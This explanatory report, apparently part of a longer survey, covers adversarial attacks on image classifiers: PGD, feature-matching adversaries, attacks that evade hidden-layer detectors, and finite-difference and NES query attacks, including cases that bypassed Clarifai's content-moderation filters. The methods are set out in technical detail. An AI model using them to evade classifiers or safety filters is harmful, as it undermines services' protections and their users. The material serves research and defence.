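# Why finite-difference and NES black-box attacks cannot target intermediate features, and how surrogate models are used instead

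## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which take in the pixels of a picture and return a label such as "bagel" or "piano". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They changed photographs by amounts that a person can hardly notice. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled the original photographs correctly but labeled the altered ones "ostrich". Random noise causes far fewer errors. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. When they used much fainter perturbations computed for the particular network,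 it classified none of the digits correctly.

Much larger models have the same weakness. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a doctored picture of a panda as a dog when tested through the same browser interfaces that customers use.

A black-box attacker can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, which is enough for some attacks. Other attacks target the hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. The attacker cannot observe these layers through the outputs, so steering them requires an indirect method.

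### The perturbation bound

Write x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation, and the attacker keeps it within a limit fixed in advance. The usual limit caps the change to any single pixel:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

The inputs that satisfy this condition make up the l-infinity ball of radius ε around x. This ball is shaped like a cube, because each pixel can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A larger value is now common. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, set ε to 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

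The bound is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopts it as a natural starting point and leaves better measures of visual similarity to later work.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular label the attacker chose. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a picture of a bagel. The untargeted attacker needs any label except "bagel", while a targeted attacker might need "piano". "Targeted" here refers to labels, which is different from targeting features inside the model.

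### Logits, softmax and hidden layers

Before it outputs a label, a classifier computes one number for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the logits for bagel, bread and piano are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is "bagel". Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities carry slightly less information than the logits. Training procedures and attackers mostly measure how wrong an answer is with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With bagel as the correct class, the loss here is 0.41, and it would rise to 2.4 if an attacker lowered the bagel probability to 0.09.

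A deep network computes its logits through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A popular choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Convolutional layers work in much the same way, but slide one small block of weights across the whole picture. A layer's outputs are called its activations.

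Cut the network after any one of its hidden layers and it falls into two functions:

f(x) = g(h(x))

Here h(x) is the list of activations at the cut, the intermediate features of x. The function g represents all the layers above the cut, which turn those features into the scores f(x), either logits or probabilities. Training determines what each feature represents. Szegedy and colleagues found that the digits that most strongly activated a single hidden unit shared visible traits, such as a round stroke at the bottom. Digits that most strongly activated a random combination of units shared traits just as clearly. They concluded that the information lies in the whole list of activations more than in any one of them, and attacks on features generally use the whole list.

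### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a loss L, a single number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and looks inside the ball for an input that makes L large. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this by repeating one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same small amount α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge. For a targeted attack, L measures the distance from the chosen label, and the step moves against the gradient to reduce it. Wang and colleagues set α to ε/10 and take ten steps for untargeted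 attacks and 300 for targeted ones, which gives some idea of how much harder it is to get one particular wrong answer.

PGD remains a standard benchmark partly because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence comes from small image datasets and does not prove the conjecture.

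The attack needs a gradient because its effect depends almost entirely on getting the sign of each pixel's change right. The simplest case is a linear model whose score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if every pixel moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score changes by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and the total typically grows only with the square root of n. A 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528 pixel values, so if the weights are all of equal size, the right signs move the score almost 400 times as far as random ones within the same bound.

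An attacker who has the weights gets the signs of the gradient from backpropagation, which uses those weights to apply the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels, first through g and then through h. The attacker can also change the loss. An output loss, such as cross-entropy, depends on the input only through the final scores f(x), while a feature loss depends on h(x), for example on its distance from the features of another picture. PGD works the same way with either loss, except that for a feature loss backpropagation starts at h(x) and skips g.

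### Levels of access

A white-box attacker has the model's weights, activations and exact gradients. Black-box attacks work without access to the weights, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls them the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. But interfaces vary widely in what they reveal. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, sorts them by what the interface returns and whether the attacker may query it at all.

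| Access | What the attacker gets for an input x | Losses the attacker can evaluate on the target model |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Scores f(x), features h(x) at any layer, exact gradients | Any output loss and any feature loss |
| Score-based, all classes | The full list of scores f(x) | Any output loss |
| Score-based, top k | Scores for the k likeliest classes | Output losses that use only those scores |
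| Decision-based | The predicted label | Only a yes-or-no loss: is the label wrong, or is it the chosen one? |
| No queries | Nothing | None |

An attacker could plausibly see the scores for every class when there are few classes, or when a customer runs an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware and can query it without limit. With all the scores, an attacker can, for example, minimise the margin loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The attack in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) stops when this loss drops below zero, because the predicted label has then changed.

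Large commercial services tend to return less. Google's Cloud Vision draws on tens of thousands of labels, and Suya and colleagues see little reason for it to report a score for each. This hurts targeted attackers most, because an attacker aiming for "piano" has no score to increase if "piano" is not among the labels returned. A face-recognition tool may report only "match" or "mismatch". A malware author may be unable to test the malware against the victim's detector beforehand. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies attackers in this last position, who have full access to other models but send no queries to the target while they build the attack.

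Researchers disagree about which of these settings is most realistic. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) considers label-only access the most realistic because most deployed applications return only a label. Suya and colleagues think attackers of deployed classifiers are most likely to see top-k scores, and were surprised to find only one attack designed for that setting. Both may be right about different products. None of the black-box settings gives the attacker h(x), so only white-box access lets an attacker evaluate a feature loss directly on the target model.

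Some attackers have partial knowledge of a model. NIST's gray-box category includes those who know the architecture but not the parameters, which is not enough to compute a feature loss because h depends on the parameters. But if a company built its classifier on a public network and left the lower layers unchanged, an attacker who recognised the network could compute h(x) on their own machine, even without knowing g.

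### What "targeting features" can mean

The phrase covers three operations that make very different demands on the attacker.

The most common is to change the input so that the features move, which makes it a feature-level attack. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start from a source picture x and a "guide" picture x_g of something else, and look for a picture close to x whose features are close to those of the guide:

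minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ

They set δ to 10 brightness steps out of 255. On Caffenet, a classifier trained on everyday photographs, they took 100 random pairs of pictures and matched the features of a layer near the output. The network never gave an altered picture the label of its source, and it gave 95 of them the label of the guide, although the loss contains no labels.

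An attacker may instead want to change the label while keeping the features normal-looking, because some defences monitor the hidden layers. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes one that compares the hidden representation of each input with those of the training data. The features still have to change, because if h(x′) equals h(x), g returns the same scores and the label does not change. To look normal, they must end up where the features of natural pictures from another class lie. Matching a guide picture achieves this too. In the tests by Sabour and colleagues on the same Caffenet layer, the altered picture and its guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and they recommend this method against defences that try to detect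 adversarial examples. An attacker could also keep an output loss and add a penalty for unusual features. With either method, the loss contains h(x′), and the attacker needs its value or its gradient.

The remaining operation leaves the input alone and adds a perturbation to the activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, call this a representation-space attack. In the notation above, it replaces g(h(x)) with g(h(x) + δ), whereas an ordinary attack on the input produces g(h(x + δ)). Their version for language models puts 80 optimised vectors before the prompt's token embeddings, and these vectors need not correspond to any text that a user could type. Such an attack requires write access to the network's internal values while it runs. A remote attacker cannot get that access through any number of queries, so they can use only the operations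 that work through the input.

### Three views of what a remote attacker needs

There is little to dispute when an attacker wants a wrong label and gets the model's full scores back. Opinions differ on the role of hidden features, and three positions are worth comparing.

Queries can be enough for an attacker who wants a wrong answer, because wrong answers show up in the target model's scores. Finite differences and Natural Evolution Strategies (NES) can estimate the gradient of an output loss from those scores alone. If an attack using this estimate produces a wrong answer, the attacker can ignore how the model represents its inputs.

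The opposing view is that targeting hidden features requires a surrogate, a model the attacker has full access to and uses in place of the target. The attacker can easily compute a feature loss on the surrogate, and hopes that an input that changes its features will change the target's in a similar way. Most research takes this approach. Suya and colleagues list losses on intermediate features among the techniques for transfer attacks, which build the adversarial example on a surrogate, and not among those for query-based attacks.

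Finally, the internals may be less hidden than the table of access levels indicates. The scores depend on the weights, so an attacker might recover some or all of the weights through a large number of well-chosen queries. This is called model extraction, and NIST classes it as a privacy attack. An attacker who recovers enough of the weights can compute the target's features, or equivalent ones, and run PGD on a feature loss as with white-box access.

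## Why an attacker would want to control hidden features

Most attacks use an output loss, which rewards a wrong label whatever happens inside the network. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) points out that the effect of these attacks on the internal features is therefore unclear. An attacker may want to control those features because the scores depend on them, so controlling them affects much more than one label. Some defences also inspect the hidden layers and reject inputs whose activations look unusual, so a wrong label is not enough to get past them. Attackers also use feature losses to help attacks transfer between models. The studies below gave the attacker white-box access, so they show what control over features can achieve, but not whether a remote attacker could get it.

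### Copying the features of another picture

The scores depend on the picture only through h(x), so an altered picture x′ with almost the same features as a guide picture x_g will normally get almost the same scores. Any other program that uses those features, such as an image search that retrieves pictures with similar activations, will normally give almost the same results for both pictures too. The attacker doesn't need to know how that program works.

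The feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues rely on this. They minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_g)‖² while keeping pixel changes within a bound δ. In one example, the source image shows a car and the guide image shows a dog. A run on Caffenet with their usual settings goes as follows.

The attacker puts the dog through the network once and records its activations at FC7, the last hidden layer, as a list of 4,096 numbers. The altered picture starts as an exact copy of the car. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels:

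∇‖h(x′) − h(x_g)‖² = 2 J(x′)ᵀ ( h(x′) − h(x_g) )

The bracket contains the remaining gap at each of the 4,096 activations. J(x′) is the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every pixel value, and it turns those gaps into a direction of change for the 154,587 pixel values. Backpropagation computes the product without writing out the matrix. The L-BFGS-B optimiser then chooses the next picture, using gradients from earlier iterations to estimate how the loss curves, and keeps each pixel within 10 brightness steps of its value in the car picture. Sabour and colleagues allowed up to 500 iterations. In their example, the finished picture still looks like the car, but its activations are almost identical to the dog's.

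The measure of success was the final distance to the guide divided by the starting distance. At FC7 the average ratio was 0.32 with δ = 5 and 0.12 with δ = 10. The second convolutional layer, an early one, was much harder to control, with a ratio of 0.66 at δ = 10 and still 0.45 at δ = 25.

The labels followed the features even more closely on the other networks tested than on Caffenet. The altered pictures received the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG CNN-S, all trained on the same everyday photographs, and on two versions of AlexNet trained wholly or partly on pictures of places.

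An ordinary label attack leaves much more of the network's original processing in place than a feature adversary does. Sabour and colleagues counted the units that were active in both the source and the altered picture, as a share of those active in either. At FC7 the share was 39% for label attacks and 12% for feature adversaries, and at the fifth convolutional layer it was 70% and 33%. The features of label attacks were also less typical of natural pictures, while those of feature adversaries fitted in well among their neighbours.

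An attacker can apparently copy features even from an untrained network, where they have no meaning. This counts against the idea that feature adversaries exploit what the network has learned. Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on Caffenet with random weights, and the ratio at FC7 with δ = 10 was 0.26. With orthonormal random weights it was 0.12, the same as for the trained network. They suggest that the structure of deep networks may be partly responsible.

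### Defences that compare activations with the training data

A wrong label alone may not defeat some defences, such as deep k-nearest neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel, who proposed it in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, reasoned that an adversarial picture is close to its true class in the early layers but in the wrong class by the final ones, so its path through the layers should look inconsistent.

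For each layer, the defence finds the 75 training examples whose activations are most similar to those of the input. It then counts, over all layers, the neighbours whose label differs from a candidate label j:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers of (neighbours of x whose label is not j)

A low count means that the training data support the label. To judge whether a count is low enough, the defence compares it with counts from a calibration set of a few hundred held-out labelled examples. The support for label j is the share of calibration examples whose count for their true label is at least α(x, j). The defence predicts the label with the most support and reports that support as the prediction's credibility.

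Suppose the network has four layers, which gives 300 neighbours, and the calibration set has 750 examples. If 294 neighbours of a clean "3" are threes, α(x, 3) = 6. If 600 calibration examples have a count of 6 or more, the credibility is 600/750 = 0.8. Suppose an attacker then alters the digit so that the later layers place it among the eights. If 180 neighbours are now eights and the other 120, mostly in the early layers, are still threes, the defence predicts "8" and α(x, 8) = 120. If only 15 calibration examples have a count of 120 or more, the credibility is 0.02, and the operator can reject the input.

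The defence had mixed results against attacks designed for the undefended network. One attack that searches for very small perturbations reduced the network's accuracy on handwritten digits to 0.7%, while the defence still classified 94.4% of the same pictures correctly. The defence classified only 16.8% correctly against an iterated gradient attack similar to PGD, although most of its wrong predictions had low credibility.

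Papernot and McDaniel also tried feature adversaries, which match the first layer's activations to those of a guide image from another class. These succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of photographed house numbers. They were somewhat reassured that many of the successful images had become ambiguous to people too.

That test was too weak. Sitawarin and Wagner repeated it on handwritten digits with a tighter pixel bound in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019). First-layer matching reduced the defence's accuracy from 98.8% on clean digits to 88.9%, while their own attack, which took account of all the layers that the defence reads, reduced it to 17.4%. An attacker doesn't need to copy a single guide, because the defence fails once enough neighbours come from the wrong class. Average credibility fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but Sitawarin and Wagner found that using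 it to catch their attacks would significantly reduce accuracy on clean digits. Their follow-up, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), tested three defences that search for neighbours in hidden layers and found none more robust than an ordinary network trained on adversarial examples.

### Feature matching against other defences

Deep k-nearest neighbours is only one design, and the two follow-up studies used only handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences and built a separate attack for each. All thirteen were claimed to withstand white-box attackers, so the tests used white-box access. Their best-known results for feature matching, success rates of 99% and 100% on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, both come from attacks on the same defence.

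That defence, from the 2019 paper *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust?*, is a generative classifier. It passes the picture through part of an existing VGG network and feeds the resulting features to further networks trained to reconstruct the features and the label. A detector then rejects inputs whose class probabilities are unusual for the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise the detector's measure directly, which was slow and did not work. They then picked a clean picture from another class and matched the label scores that one of the inner networks produced for it, which fooled the classifier and the detector together 99% of the time. Matching the VGG features was simpler and succeeded every time, as one would expect, since everything after the VGG layer, including the detector, works from those features.

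On handwritten digits, the same defence takes raw pixels as input, and each adversarial image succeeded with 90% probability. The defence is random and misclassifies clean digits up to 10% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues used a related attack on *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 defence that adds noise to the input and checks whether the logits shift suspiciously. *The Odds are Odd* reported detecting 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. The attack made the altered picture's logits match those of a clean picture from another class. The label changed every time, and the detector caught 17% of the pictures, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the loss over random noise, the detector caught none. They call this a feature-level attack, but logits are the model's final scores, so in this report's terms they minimised an output loss.

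Another defence assigns each class a fixed point in feature space and gives a picture the label of the point nearest its features. Standard attacks reduced the defence's accuracy to 24%, while moving the features directly towards a wrong class's point reduced it to under 0.5%.

Feature matching works against such different designs because any statistic computed from the copied features looks normal, even one the attacker hasn't thought of. However, a small perturbation must be able to change the features enough to match. Tramèr and colleagues note that this is difficult in networks trained on adversarial examples, and expect that logit matching would probably fail if the noise test protected such a network.

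### Newer detectors

Researchers are still building detectors that read hidden layers, and these appear to work well against attacks that aren't designed to evade them. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares several on AlexNet and CIFAR-10 against sixteen families of standard attacks. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far the activations of the last hidden layer lie from typical values, reached 0.925.

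The results change when the attacker targets the detector. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked five detectors on CIFAR-10, each through its own score, and reported how many successful adversarial images each detector accepted.

| Detector | What it reads | Adversarial pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden activations | 100% |
| Logistic classifier | Hidden activations | 98% |
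| Energy | Logits | 99% |
| Highest softmax probability | Final probabilities | 99% |
| Verifier trained on such attacks | Output of a second network | 57% |

Their Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.0055, so it almost always rated the adversarial images as more normal than the clean ones. The network and the exact detector differ from those in the AlexNet comparison, but these differences can hardly explain a drop from 0.925. Against an attacker with full access, reading the hidden layers gave no real advantage over reading the scores.

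The verifier did better because its training included attacks on itself. It reads no activations of the protected classifier when in use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used hidden activations to design some of its training examples, but omitting this step lowered the acceptance rate to 51%. The improvement was also narrow, since the acceptance rate was about 96% when the attack limited the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel.

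Reading hidden layers also makes a detector dependent on one network, so it may stop working when the owner replaces that network. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem by adapting the new network's features to the old detector. *FeatureLens* (2025) avoids the dependence by computing 51 statistics from the image itself, such as measures of its frequencies and edges.

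### When a wrong label is enough

An attacker who only wants a wrong label from a classifier with no detector does not need to control hidden features. In Papernot and McDaniel's tests, the iterated gradient attack with an ordinary output loss reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 99.2% to 0.7% on handwritten digits and from 93.4% to 6.5% on traffic signs, which left little room for a feature loss to do better.

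Matching hidden features is also harder than changing the label. To change the label, an attacker only has to raise one wrong score above the correct one, while matching FC7 requires bringing 4,096 activations close to their targets. The attacker also has to choose a layer and a guide image, and a poor choice can make the attack fail. With handwritten digits and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. On a version of Caffenet retrained to recognise photographic styles, matching FC7 often failed, although matching the class scores worked easily.

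Even against a detector, the gain from a feature loss can be small. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest loss and adding to it only when it fails. On the generative classifier, ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy part of its score had already brought CIFAR-10 accuracy below 5%. The detector caught only 10% of those pictures, and feature matching dealt with the remaining failures.

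A remote attacker may not know whether a detector is present, although rejected queries would be a hint. If there is one, the access the attacker needs depends on which values the detector uses. The noise test in *The Odds are Odd* uses only differences between logits, which an attacker can recover from the returned probabilities because log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ. An attacker who gets the full list of scores can therefore evaluate a logit-matching loss with queries alone. For a detector like deep k-nearest neighbours, the corresponding loss contains the hidden features h(x′), which the scores do not include.

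## The case for queries: finite differences and NES

An attacker who sees the target model's scores can make many small changes to the input and use the score differences to estimate which way to move each pixel. Supporters argue that this makes a surrogate unnecessary. An attack computed on a surrogate may fail on the target because the two models respond differently to the same picture, whereas an estimate made from the target's own scores doesn't have to transfer between models. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) call their version "pseudo back propagation" and liken it to a white-box attack on the target.

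Query attacks also have practical advantages. The attacker needs neither a surrogate model nor data resembling the target's training set, as Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) point out in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that training a surrogate to resemble the target also takes substantial resources. Targeted examples often transfer poorly from surrogates to the target. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) cite an attack on the commercial image service Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples computed on a group of surrogates worked.

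On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' query attack made the target give a chosen wrong label in 96.8% of attempts, while the better of the two surrogate attacks they tested succeeded in 11.5%. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target, which should have helped. But they trained it on only 150 images and synthetic variations of them, so the result is limited evidence about surrogates in general.

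### Finite differences

Write F(x) for the output loss L(f(x), y), so that the attacker can compute F at any input from one query. Let eᵢ be a change of one unit in pixel value i alone. If F is smooth, its values just above and just below x are

F(x + h·eᵢ) = F(x) + h·F′ + (h²/2)·F″ + (h³/6)·F‴ + …

F(x − h·eᵢ) = F(x) − h·F′ + (h²/2)·F″ − (h³/6)·F‴ + …

where the derivatives are those along pixel value i. Subtracting the second line from the first removes F(x) and F″, and dividing by 2h leaves the symmetric finite difference:

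ĝᵢ = [ F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ) ] / (2h) = F′ + (h²/6)·F‴ + …

The error shrinks with the square of h. A one-sided difference, which compares F(x + h·eᵢ) with F(x), would have an error proportional to h.

Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If h is too small, the two scores become too similar to tell apart. A service that accepts only 8-bit images would also round away a change of 0.0001, since one brightness step is about 0.004.

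For a targeted attack, ZOO minimises the gap between the log probability of the most likely other class and that of the target class. The logarithms matter because a well-trained classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one class. The target class may start at 0.0006%, where even a large relative increase barely changes the raw probability.

Finite differences are expensive on large images because each pixel value needs two queries. Inception-v3, an image classifier that researchers often attack, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. Ilyas and colleagues give Clarifai's price as at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a single gradient would cost about $1,280. A targeted PGD attack with 300 steps would need about 161 million queries.

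ZOO therefore never computes a full gradient. In each round it picks 128 pixel values, uses 256 queries to estimate their derivatives, and updates only those values. On large pictures it also searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size, which leaves 3,072 numbers to adjust. Chen and colleagues allowed 1,500 rounds per picture, or 384,000 queries, and made Inception-v3 mislabel 88.9% of their test pictures. The white-box attack they imitated succeeded every time, with about a third of the distortion.

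They also tried one deliberately difficult targeted attack, turning a bagel into a grand piano. It first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and only because they refined the coarse grid in stages during the attack.

### Changing groups of pixels together

Bhagoji and colleagues cut the cost by changing several pixel values at once. They divide the pixel values at random into groups of k and estimate one number for each group:

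[ F(x + δ·v) − F(x − δ·v) ] / (2δk)

Here v is 1 for every member of the group and 0 elsewhere, and δ replaces h. The result is the average of the group's derivatives, which the attacker uses for every member. If a group of four has derivatives 4, 2, 1 and −1, the average is 1.5, so three of the pixel values move the right way and the one with derivative −1 moves the wrong way.

Grouping pixel values greatly reduces the number of queries and only slightly lowers the success rate. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so ten attack steps with full finite differences take 61,440 queries. Bhagoji and colleagues used that many against a 32-layer network, and every targeted attack succeeded. With pixel values in groups of eight, they needed about 8,000 queries and succeeded 97% of the time. A more principled method, which measures slopes along the directions in which natural pictures vary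 most, succeeded only 81% of the time with the same number of queries, and it requires data similar to the training set.

Full finite-difference estimates were about as useful as exact gradients. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked three handwritten-digit classifiers whose training had included adversarial examples as a defense. White-box attacks succeeded on 78.5%, 96.2% and 11.0% of digits, and the same attacks with finite differences succeeded on 76.5%, 96.4% and 11.6%. The third network resisted both, so its robustness did not come from hidden gradients.

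They also attacked Clarifai's filter for sexual content, with a 95.2% success rate on a sample of only 21 pictures, using around 200 queries per picture. In a separate example, Clarifai's moderation model classified a picture of a drug and a syringe as "safe" after 197 queries.

### Natural Evolution Strategies

NES changes every pixel value at once, in random directions. It is a general optimisation method that Ilyas and colleagues adapted to adversarial examples. Its estimator has a short derivation.

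The attacker starts by choosing a search distribution, a cloud of random pictures around x:

θ = x + σu

Here u contains one independent standard normal number for each pixel value, and σ sets the width of the cloud. Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001. Write π(θ | x) for the probability density of the cloud. The attacker now considers the average loss over the cloud in place of the loss at x:

J(x) = E[F(θ)] = ∫ F(θ) π(θ | x) dθ

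Moving x moves the cloud, but it does not change the loss of any particular picture θ. The gradient therefore acts only on the density, which the attacker chose and knows exactly:

∇J(x) = ∫ F(θ) ∇ₓπ(θ | x) dθ

To estimate this integral by sampling, the attacker needs to write it as an average over the cloud. The log-derivative identity, ∇π = π · ∇log π, does this:

∇J(x) = E[ F(θ) ∇ₓ log π(θ | x) ]

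For a normal distribution, log π(θ | x) is −‖θ − x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is (θ − x)/σ², which equals u/σ. So

∇J(x) = (1/σ) · E[ F(x + σu) · u ]

An attacker could draw some directions, query the target once for each, and average. The estimate would be very noisy, though. Almost all of F(x + σu) is just F(x), which says nothing about direction but still multiplies the random vector u. Ilyas and colleagues therefore query each direction u together with its opposite, −u, and F(x) cancels. With n such pairs, and thus 2n queries, the estimator is

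ĝ = (1/(2nσ)) · Σᵢ [ F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

Each term is a symmetric finite difference along the direction uᵢ, multiplied by that direction. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step, using the signs of ĝ instead of the true gradient's signs.

ĝ estimates the gradient of the averaged loss J, a blurred version of F. The difference is small when the cloud is narrow. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, prove that for a smooth loss the expected estimate approaches the true gradient as σ shrinks. They leave open whether the attack is guaranteed to converge with a finite number of directions, as any real attack must use.

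### A small example, and why dimension matters

Suppose an image has two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and the loss is F = 3x₁ + 2x₂, so the true gradient is (3, 2). The attacker starts at x = (0, 0) with σ = 0.1 and tries the directions (1, −1) and (1, 1).

For (1, −1), the two queries return 0.1 and −0.1. Dividing their difference by 2σ gives a slope of 1, so this pair contributes 1 · (1, −1) = (1, −1). For (1, 1), the queries return 0.5 and −0.5, so the slope is 5 and the pair contributes 5 · (1, 1) = (5, 5). The average of (1, −1) and (5, 5) is (3, 2), which equals the true gradient.

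The result is exact because these two directions are perpendicular and have the right length, which is rarely true of random draws. For example, the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have slopes of 4 and 3.5. Their contributions, (4, 2) and (1.75, 3.5), average to (2.875, 2.75), which has the right signs but too large a second number. An attacker who drew (1, −1) twice would estimate the gradient as (1, −1) and move the second pixel value the wrong way.

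In general, a pair contributes (u · g)u, where g is the true gradient. This equals g on average over all possible draws, but any single draw also contains a component in a random, unwanted direction. With d pixel values and n pairs, the expected squared error for a linear loss is

E‖ĝ − g‖² = ((d + 1)/n) · ‖g‖²

With NES, the attacker needs about d pairs of queries, or 2d queries, to bring the typical error down to the length of the gradient itself. Finite differences would give the exact gradient of a linear loss with the same number. NES therefore needs no fewer queries to measure the whole gradient accurately, but it can save queries because a very inaccurate estimate is enough for an attacker.

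Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, for each estimate. With 268,203 pixel values, the formula gives an error about 100 times as long as the gradient. In a linear model with weights of equal size, only about 50.4% of the signs would be right, and one step would raise the loss by 0.8% of what a step with perfect signs achieves. That is still about four times the typical effect of a random step. A random step is also as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, while a step based on the estimate nearly always raises it, so the small gains add up over many steps.

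Attackers like to search for a coarse perturbation and enlarge it because this reduces d in the formula. But it also rules out all the finer perturbations, one of which might have worked.

### The results of 2018

Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked 1,000 test pictures, gave each a random target class, and allowed no pixel value to change by more than 0.05, about 13 brightness levels out of 255. With all the scores available, 99.2% of the attacks produced the target label, and the median successful attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50 queries each. By the rough calculation above, which ignores the pixel bound, 231 steps achieve about as much as two steps with every sign right.

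At Clarifai's price, 11,550 queries would cost about $22. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation methods, though they did not directly compare it with ZOO because ZOO measures distortion differently.

They then made the task harder by returning only the top label and its score. The original picture then gives no score for the target label, so the attack starts from a picture of the target class. It alternates between moving this picture as close to the original as it can without losing the target label and using NES to raise the target's score. This succeeded for 93.6% of pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries.

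When the classifier returns only labels, there is no score to differentiate, so Ilyas and colleagues constructed one. They add small random noise to the current picture 50 times and check how often the classifier still returns the target label. A picture deep inside the target class keeps its label more often than one near the edge, so this frequency serves as the score. Each value takes 50 queries instead of one. In a smaller test of 100 pictures, the attack succeeded on 90% with a median of 2.7 million queries, or about $6,500 at the same price.

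A version of the top-label attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, which returns a varying number of labels with scores that are neither probabilities nor logits. The service labelled an altered photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%. This was a single demonstration, with a perturbation bound of 0.1, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

Bhagoji and colleagues thought their own grouping method was better. On CIFAR-10, with 7,680 queries each, it succeeded on 99% of pictures, against 88% for a method they consider equivalent to NES. But the comparison doesn't settle which estimator is better, because they took a step after every pair of queries, while Ilyas and colleagues averaged 25 pairs first, and the NES-like attack left less distortion.

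### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

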